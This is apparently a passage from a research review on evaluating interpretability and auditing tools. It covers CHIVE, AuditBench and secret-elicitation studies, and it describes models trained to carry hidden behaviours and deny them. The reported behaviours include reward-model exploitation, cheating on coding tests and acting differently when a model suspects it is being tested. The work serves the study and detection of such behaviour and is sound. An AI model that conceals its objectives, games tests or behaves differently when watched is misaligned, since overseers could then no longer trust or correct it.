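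A transcript doesn't establish what caused an answer, so descriptions of a model's activations could in principle help more with that question. Denamganaï tested whether interpretability methods could detect when a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, using runs without the hint to check. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the text produced by a natural-language autoencoder, an activation oracle or the logit lens contained little of this information. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test and found that scores stopped improving early in training, even with changes to the autoencoder that raised most of their other scores. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and cite CHIVE in support.

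If Bazzani and Mossing are right, better descriptions won't help. Denamganaï's probe suggests instead that the tools leave out information the activations contain. The probe is the more direct evidence, but it learned from many labelled examples of the same kind of hint. CHIVE's claims concern thousands of unrelated edits, and nobody has shown that activations reveal the effects of those. Attempts to improve activation oracles haven't settled the question either. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports only marginal gains in capability from four changes to how the oracles are trained, and Karvonen and colleagues got no uplift for Qwen3-8B from oracles they trained on similar extra data.

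### What the test leaves out

All three of CHIVE's tools read activations. None used gradients, the method that worked on planted rules. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes may require access to a model's weights or circuits. Their rule against interventions doesn't clearly exclude gradients, which are computed on the original prompt, but the case is borderline because attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what an intervention would do. Gradients would also be harder to apply in CHIVE than on the car models, which gave one-word answers. In CHIVE, the behaviour is a property of a response of up to 500 tokens, and the tester would first have to decide which tokens express it.

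CHIVE's ban on interventions stops predictors from simply running the experiment, but it also prevents CHIVE from evaluating some of the most successful uses of interpretability. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

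It is also unclear how much room there was for improvement. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour only matched Opus 4.8 on the filtered claims. On the unfiltered claims, the larger of these models beat Opus 4.8 by 0.033, so there is at least a little room to improve on what a strong model can predict from the transcript.

Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest explanations, which people can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had helped to explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60%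 of attempts, and usually in all attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and someone who knows the cause may give it away in the description. Still, anyone claiming a discovery with these tools could easily include a language model's guesses as a baseline.

### The test as a proxy

Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so Karvonen and colleagues defend CHIVE only as a stand-in for questions that no experiment can settle. They add that almost any test with a reliable answer key has this limitation. They consider the stand-in useful if its questions have the same form as the real ones, which here means explaining why a model did something unusual.

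In a blog post about the work, they concede that the match is imperfect. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a model may represent something like deceiving a grader more clearly. Anthropic's reports also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it considered bypassing its permissions legitimate. But such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise, and that is also a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". They also point out that most case studies in such reports don't compare the tool with a careful reading of the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

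Samuel Marks, a co-author, takes a similar position in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He considers the test fair and lowered his opinion of the tools because of it, but he never expected them to be most useful here. He thinks a better use would be checking whether a model avoids doing serious harm only because it suspects a test. Checking this from outside would require a scenario in which the model could seriously hurt people, and it is very difficult to build one realistic enough to fool the model.

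*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) makes the general case for such stand-ins. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct an activation. They later decided this was a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't.

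Nanda and colleagues suggest judging a proxy task by whether success on it would convince you of progress towards the real goal. They also warn against optimising for it too hard. A lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Similarly, a tool could do well on CHIVE by spotting misleading names and memorised associations, yet reveal little about a model that hides its motives. CHIVE is therefore more useful for identifying weak tools than for confirming that a tool is good.

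Some researchers think judging methods this way will hold the field back. One commenter on the post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have said in advance what Newton's work would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, but think curiosity-driven work already gets more than its share of effort. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field that tries to measure both understanding and practical results will end up pursuing only the practical results.

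In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the aim of understanding networks completely, partly because such knowledge is more likely to apply to future models that differ from today's. Gao agrees that researchers need measurable feedback but wants different measures. One is whether a model still performs as well after researchers replace its activations with those an explanation predicts. Another is whether a behaviour survives after they remove everything outside a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

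Gao's measures test whether an explanation is complete, which CHIVE doesn't attempt, but they don't include a black-box baseline. A circuit could reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still not help someone who could have predicted that behaviour by reading the conversation.

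## Giving the tools to an auditor searching for hidden behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues told their predictors which edit to consider and which behaviour it might change. An auditor has to identify a model's hidden behaviour without a list of candidates, but can usually ask the model anything and follow up on the answers.

A predictor given a possible cause needs evidence that the cause affects the behaviour, which activation readouts failed to provide on natural behaviour. An auditor's main difficulty is thinking of what the hidden behaviour might be, and a vague clue may be enough for that. If AI regulation keeps coming up in a readout for prompts on other subjects, the auditor can ask the model about AI regulation and see what it writes. But the baseline is also harder to beat than ten fixed answers, because an auditor without tools can put all its effort into questioning the model.

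### The AuditBench models and tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, invent citations about AI safety, or become far peppier as a conversation goes on.

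The researchers trained models to have each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either supervised fine-tuning on replies that don't reveal it or KTO, a method that also uses replies that do reveal it as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of training them and two kinds of secrecy training gives 56 models.

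The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and in most runs has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if a language model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. Each combination of target model and tool gets 16 runs.

Three of the tools let the auditor control more of the target's input. The auditor can write the opening words of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text with no chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues count these as black-box tools, although many chat services don't allow them. In the batch versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them on the target and returns the results.

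| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text continuation, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text continuation in batches | 58.0% |

Of the five white-box tools, three read activations: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. The other two steer the target, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations while it writes. One vector is meant to make it more honest, and the other imitates the effect of prefilling. Averaged over the five tools, the change in success depends on how the target was trained:

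| Behaviour learned from | Secrecy training | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Supervised | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The gain and the losses roughly cancel, so the average uplift across the benchmark is close to zero. The activation oracle and the prefilling vector did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The honesty vector lowered success over all 56 models to 22.3%.

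Even the gain of 6.7 points should be discounted somewhat. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with supervised secrecy training, and six of these are among the 14 in which the white-box tools helped. The hidden behaviour of one of the six is hostility to AI regulation. The auditor identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with the activation oracle. Both tools clearly helped here, but this one model adds 5.8 points to the oracle's average gain across the 14 models. With prefilling or text continuation in batches, the auditor found the same behaviour in 15 runs.

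The best black-box tool, text continuation in batches, worked mainly on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of these models, which implies only about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will probably produce similar documents when asked to continue plain text, so the tool may be recovering the training data. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

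In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on several hundred models with known behaviours, all fine-tuned from the same base. When they add these weights to a new model fine-tuned from that base, it tends to describe its hidden behaviour if asked. An auditor with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one.

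That lead may not hold up. Sheshadri and colleagues found that 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the model's reply, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. Their best black-box tool now scores 58.0%, which suggests that Shenoy and colleagues made their comparison before the correction. The adapter is also hard to classify as white-box or black-box, because adding it requires access to the weights but the information comes from asking the model.

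### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

A tool can return the right clue without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it because they also tested each tool without the auditor, using a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour to judge whether the tool's output pointed towards it. This judge can recognise a clue much more easily than an auditor that hasn't been told what to look for.

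One of the models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the auditors asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Auditors can also misread black-box evidence. Petri, an automated tester that puts a model through many scenarios, produced summaries that directly described the peppy model's growing enthusiasm, but the auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

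A readout also takes effort that the auditor could have spent on questions. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the others almost never raised. The honesty vector made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditors pursued these false leads.

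Some tools failed because the auditor hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing text one prompt at a time, the auditor never tried it. A batch version of the tool reliably exposed some behaviours in the document-trained models, but the one-at-a-time version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Both versions gave the same access to the model, so the batch version did better because it ran many varied prompts automatically.

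A low score in an audit is therefore weak evidence that the readout contains nothing useful. This applies to the circuit graphs, which GPT-5.1 had to read as text. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as auditors become more capable. But better auditors would presumably also learn more from plain chat, so the uplift from a tool could rise or fall.

### A hidden objective and three kinds of secret

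The best-known success for interpretability in auditing was in a game Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the target as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which a single hidden motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The motivation was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's responses during training. Three of four teams of human auditors found the motivation.

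Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques the teams used, and there were only four teams, so we can't tell from the result how much the autoencoders helped. The same study introduced user sampling, a black-box technique that later outscored the white-box tools in AuditBench.

Simply asking such a model questions reveals little. Shenoy and colleagues asked an open copy of it, built on Llama 3.3 70B, 100 general questions, and its answers revealed 2 of its 52 habits. With their adapter, its answers revealed 16, but never the objective that connects the habits.

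Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in which automated auditors investigated the original target. Auditors with a natural-language autoencoder were better at finding the root cause than auditors without one. Unlike the auditors in earlier work, they could also succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour. This result supports the use of activation readouts, and it fits the idea that they are more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for testing one.

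Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compare white-box and black-box methods more directly. They trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another follows an instruction that appears in the prompt only in encoded form. The third answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman. A small language model then tries to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without a tool's output.

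These are the scores when someone asks the model for its secret directly:

| Secret | Exchange only | Best activation readout | Prefilling | User sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| Encoded instruction | 13.4 | 52.2 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| User's gender | 50.5 | 87.0 | 95.5 | 97.7 |

The score for the word and the gender is the percentage of correct guesses. The score for the instruction, out of 100, is how similar the best of five guesses was to the actual instruction.

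The readouts added a lot in two of the three cases, but user sampling beat them in all three. The best readout was the logit lens for the word, cosine similarity with token embeddings for the instruction, and autoencoder labels for the gender, so an auditor who didn't know the secret wouldn't have known which to trust.

The readouts did much better on the secret word when the model was giving hints. The guesser named the word 42.1% of the time from a single hint, and 85.1% of the time with the best readout. When Cywiński and colleagues gave it readouts from the original model, which had never learned the secret, its success rate fell to between 9% and 30%. So the useful information came from the fine-tuning, not from the readout's format or the extra text.

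However, 42.1% is a weak baseline because the guesser was a model with 4 billion parameters that saw one hint and had one guess. A stronger auditor could have asked for more hints, and Cywiński and colleagues accept that an ordinary conversation might uncover the secrets.

These results differ from those on the planted car rules partly because the secret word is missing from the prompt. If an auditor finds "gold" in the activations while a model is talking about Olympic medals and wedding rings, the auditor has learned something that wasn't in the prompt.

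### What narrow training leaves behind

Even a relevant word in the activations may be a side effect of how researchers built the model. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. They found that this made the white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the final version, they trained the models on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

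Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, investigated the problem in 33 models with planted facts, preferences or bad advice. They ran each model, and the version from before fine-tuning, on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens they calculated

trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

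They then translated this vector into tokens and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary", although the web passages had nothing to do with baking. When they added the vector during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake baking.

The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this in three models by replacing the part of the activation that lies along the trace with its value from before fine-tuning. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the constant signal had been making those predictions worse.

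An auditor can use these traces to identify what a model was fine-tuned to do. Minder and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5 the decoded tokens, samples of steered text and five prompts to put to the models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent did so for 82% when it had the traces but no prompts.

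That is 52 points better than an agent with ten times as many prompts, but the advantage may not carry over to behaviour that arises in ordinary training. When Minder and colleagues examined models that had general chat training, they found few traces or none. Adding an equal amount of web text to the fine-tuning data also removed most of the effect, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. The method also needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

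### Same behaviour, different training

Adding unrelated data doesn't reliably fix the problem. Szablewski and colleagues trained some of their models with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. Across eight comparisons, an activation oracle was much less accurate with the extra data in two, much more accurate in two, and about as accurate in four.

Distillation had a larger and more consistent effect. Szablewski and colleagues collected responses from a model with a planted behaviour and trained a fresh model from a different family on them. The new model showed the behaviour as often as the first, although it was not trained on the first model's training material.

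| How the model acquired the habit | Accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Preference training built into the model's normal training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model that had separate preference training | 6.0% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training text is stylistically odd and leaves a mark that the distilled models don't inherit. If so, a test that uses only directly trained models will overstate what the oracle can do. No simple correction would fix this, because the ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the base model and the tool. Chance seems to have little effect, since retraining on the same data in a different order hardly changed the scores for the one habit they checked.

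Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how much training damages a model. Besides retraining the car models, they planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One set of models favours diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favours low doses for Asian patients. An auditor saw ten biased answers from each of 163 models and had 15 turns to work out the pattern. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias.

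The black-box auditor was much more successful with models that expressed their bias openly. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning explicitly relied on the bias when it gave a biased answer, and this rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's success. When the rate is high, crediting a white-box tool with finding the bias would again ignore the elicitation confounder. A fair test of white-box tools should therefore report results separately for models that rarely mention their bias.

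All three white-box tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped the auditor with the race bias. But steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

White-box tools were also not consistently more or less informative on models that had kept more of their original abilities. Among the models with the race bias, a variant of the logit lens gave more relevant readouts on those that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but among those with the gender bias, its readouts were less relevant on models that had kept more of their general chat ability (−0.40).

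Wang and colleagues' practical advice is to use preference training and then blend the result with the original model:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In a model with the age bias, setting q = 0.8 left the bias about as frequent and restored some of the lost ability. They advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' advice, but the medical models had almost no readable traces to remove. The chat data also made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons.

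### What to settle before the audit

The query limit should cover the tools as well as the auditor. In AuditBench, the 25,000-token limit excludes the tools' output. One call to a batch tool can run 100 new prompts on the target, chosen to follow up a hint from the auditor, while the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle always use the same 50 prompts. Part of the black-box tools' lead may therefore come from more and better-chosen queries. A fairer comparison would let the auditor choose the prompts for the white-box tools too, and cap the total number of runs on the target. Wang and colleagues partly address this by counting each use of a white-box tool as two turns.

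Minder and colleagues gave the black-box side 50 prompts against five for the other side, so the number of queries can't explain their result. The weakness of their test is that most of the models came from narrow fine-tuning without unrelated data. Before running any tool, an evaluator should choose several training methods, including distillation, and adjust them until each produces the behaviour equally often. The evaluator should report results separately for each training method, because an average can hide a gain in one group and a loss in another, as it would in AuditBench. The final test should exclude the models used to develop the tools.

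Equal effort also means equal preparation. If researchers spend weeks filtering the output of an autoencoder, they should put comparable work into the chat-only auditor's prompts and into ways of running them in bulk. Both auditors should also get the same background information. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. In one condition, its auditors could look up the target's real results on a published benchmark.

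With ten guesses, an auditor could easily name a hidden behaviour as common as flattery by luck. A guessing baseline like the one Karvonen and colleagues used would show how many behaviours a language model can name without seeing the target model.

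## Putting attributions into words, and the model's own explanations

An auditor can have the right clue and still fail to use it, as happened with several AuditBench tools. A plain sentence, such as "the model mainly relied on this part of the text", might be easier to use. A model can also write such sentences about itself when asked for its reasons. Researchers compare both kinds of explanation by simulatability, meaning how much they help a reader predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

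In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with human readers, on text and tables, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. The readers' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them. In 2023, Mills and colleagues released ALMANACS, a benchmark in which a language model replaces the human reader. They tested four kinds of explanation, including Integrated Gradients and the target model's own reasons. On average, none did better than giving no explanation.

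Predictors have since become much more capable, and recent results are more positive. But a capable predictor may learn about the question from an explanation, rather than about the model. For example, if a model explains that a passage never mentions some person, a reader can answer related questions better, and so can better predict any competent model's answers. A test therefore needs to check whether another model's explanation would have helped just as much.

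### Sentences, single words and written reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models read Wikipedia passages and answer questions about them. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, saw one question and a model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the models could reply "NA" to these.

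The attributions came from MExGen, which alters parts of the passage and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. It ranks the sentences, then the words within the top sentence, and a fixed template puts the result into English. MExGen doesn't read weights, activations or gradients, so its success wouldn't show that looking inside a model helps. Its results can still show which form of attribution helps a predictor most.

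The table gives the uplift in the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent paraphrase of the attribution | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
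| Reason given after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words don't help because they can repeat part of the answer, which the predictor has already seen. For example, when asked who patented an engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the top word was "Arthur".

Hong and Roth repeated the test on Llama with randomly chosen sentences. The average uplift was 4.5 points, against 16.9 for the most influential sentence, so the choice of sentence matters. But GPT-5-mini's prompt contained the questions, the answer and the explanation, not the passage, so any sentence from the passage gave it text that it otherwise lacked and the target model had. The sentence behind one answer may also be more likely than a random one to bear on the next question, because the unanswerable questions were written to resemble answerable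 ones. In that case, the sentence would help predict any model given the passage. Including the whole passage in GPT-5-mini's prompt in both conditions would settle whether the missing text explains the uplift.

There are other reasons to doubt the result for sentences. The uplift for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 when DeepSeek-R1 was the predictor. Given the same sentences, the two predictors disagreed in about 60% of cases on whether Llama would answer at all. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each target, and this model, unlike the predictors, was given the passage. Training it to produce the influential sentence as well as the answer changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points.

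Written reasoning held up better, with an uplift of 17.9 points for Llama under DeepSeek-R1. But it also gives the predictor information about the passage. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed 1890. In its reasoning on the earlier question, the model had mentioned that the passage covers only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction to "NA". In another case, understanding the passage better made GPT-5-mini's prediction worse. The model had written in its reasoning that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a man called Kusala. The follow-up question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, and GPT-5-mini changed its prediction from "El Temür" to "NA". That was probably the right answer to the question, but the model had answered "El Temür".

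Hong and Roth measured how much of the benefit is specific to one model by giving GPT-5-mini the reasoning of a different model from the one it had to predict:

| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
| Qwen | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning predicts its behaviour best, but only by a small margin. The average uplift is 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's, so about nine tenths of the benefit doesn't depend on which model wrote the reasoning. On a more lenient score that counts overlapping words, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen's behaviour slightly better than Qwen's own reasoning did.

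### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor can also do well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using classifiers such as one that reads a biography and names the person's profession. They chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct profession would therefore score 50%.

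Predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a predictor has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, and these predictors did so without seeing any of its answers. Adding explanations improved the scores little, whether they were concepts, attributions or written reasons. In one comparison, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", but the predictor's average score was 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most when the task was hard for the predictor, such as telling anger from annoyance.

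Poché and colleagues show that hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" creates a new shortcut, because an explanation can then score well by revealing what each label means. They added a dummy method that explains "surgeon" with the word "surgeon", and it beat every real concept method. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden labels, and choosing extra items that the target model gets wrong. Zhong and colleagues' planted rules avoid both problems, since general knowledge doesn't help with an arbitrary rule and the labels are just "yes" and "no".

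### A model's own reasons and another model's

Mayne and colleagues gave their predictors the same facts about each case as the target model had. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair are so similar that predicting the second answer depends mostly on the model's stated reasons. A more distant case might require other knowledge. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one, this doesn't help predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

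The normalised simulatability gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for one of the Gemma models. The unnormalised gain in accuracy was between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

Stronger predictors benefited less from explanations. The weakest of the five rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%. The strongest also achieved a smaller share of its possible improvement, about 23% against 34%, so it didn't gain less only because it had less room to improve. Results from weak predictors may therefore overstate how much an explanation would help a strong one.

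Explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to expect a different answer to the second case too often, a bias that had little to do with the target model. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Any sensible explanation of the first answer might have had this effect.

Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains, averaged over the top three models in each family:

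| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | +4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | +2.7 |

The advantage of a model's own explanation is too consistent to be chance, but it is only about one percentage point of accuracy or less. An explanation from another model family provides 88% to 95% of the benefit, which is similar to the result of Hong and Roth's test, although the tasks and models were different.

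One example shows what the remaining part can consist of. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a low salary, a junior post, age and education. The two models disagreed about a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given GPT-5.2's explanation and wrongly when given Sonnet's.

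Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where the average normalised gain was 6.0%. In one, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. For Gemma 3 12B, the normalised gain on these dilemmas was −30.4%, so a reader would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

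### People gain confidence but little accuracy

Almost all of this evidence comes from language models acting as predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. When they saw GPT-4's explanation of a related answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but a two-point difference over 700 predictions could easily be due to chance. The participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

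Some people predicted the model's next answer from an irrelevant detail in the explanation. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

Strong language-model predictors in the same study improved by about 15 points, and weak ones by about 31. This gap between people and models may partly reflect the scoring. On one type of question, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than chance. It could decline to guess, and the low score suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, explanations could have raised its score just by making it more willing to guess. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for human readers here.

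Hong and Roth's January study casts further doubt on the large uplift from written reasoning found in June. Reasoning written before an answer helped the predictor about five to seven times as much as a reason given afterwards in the June study, but in January the two helped about equally, with a slight edge for the reason given afterwards. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users helped more than their raw reasoning, which was over five times as long. The predictors in the January study and in Mayne and colleagues' study had everything the target model had been given. The June predictor lacked the passage, so the reasoning probably helped so much because it passed on the passage's contents.

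### Training a model to predict itself

Models that haven't been trained to describe what affects them may be bad at it. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to train two models on this task. In each example, they showed the model one of its own conversations with a CHIVE claim about it, and trained the model to answer yes if the claim was true and no if not. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,368.

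Training also helped Qwen3-8B say whether a hint had changed its answer, a task that was not in its training data. Before training, it said yes almost every time. In the first test, users gave their opinion on a moral question before asking for the model's view. The trained model said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of the cases where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. On multiple-choice questions with planted hints, the trained model did worse than Opus. It said yes in 83% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer and 53% of the cases where it hadn't, compared with 75% and 10% for Opus.

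A model could learn this without any special knowledge of itself, because the training data shows which kinds of edit tend to matter. To test whether self-knowledge helps, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and trained fresh copies of both on the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The training produced a useful predictor, but there was no sign that it had to be the target model.

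They also trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour. These would be more useful than yes-or-no answers because an explanation can mention a cause that nobody asked about. The explanations helped weak predictors with new claims but misled strong predictors, because they confidently described the effects of edits and were often wrong.

### The dispute over privileged self-knowledge

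A language model with privileged access would have information about its own internal state that an outside observer can't get. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces the idea with the example of people, who know when they are hungry without having to watch what they do. The paper also describes a case that only looked like privileged access. After writing a sentence, a language model could report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same sentence.

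The usual way to test whether a model can explain itself better than another model can is to train both on the same data about the first, as Karvonen and colleagues did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same pair of models and got the opposite result. Both models had to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. In one study it cites, by Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In another, by Song and colleagues, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

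The difference between Li and colleagues' result and CHIVE's may come from the task. Qwen can say what it would answer without a hint by working out its answer again, while Llama has to predict Qwen's answer. This gives Qwen an advantage that doesn't require it to observe its own reasoning. CHIVE's claims concern long responses, which a model can't reproduce internally before saying yes or no. Another possible reason, suggested by Karvonen and colleagues, is that their data covers many more kinds of behaviour. Both models may still have been learning what the target generally does, and any benefit from self-knowledge might only appear after that. They also say the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none when they used hints.

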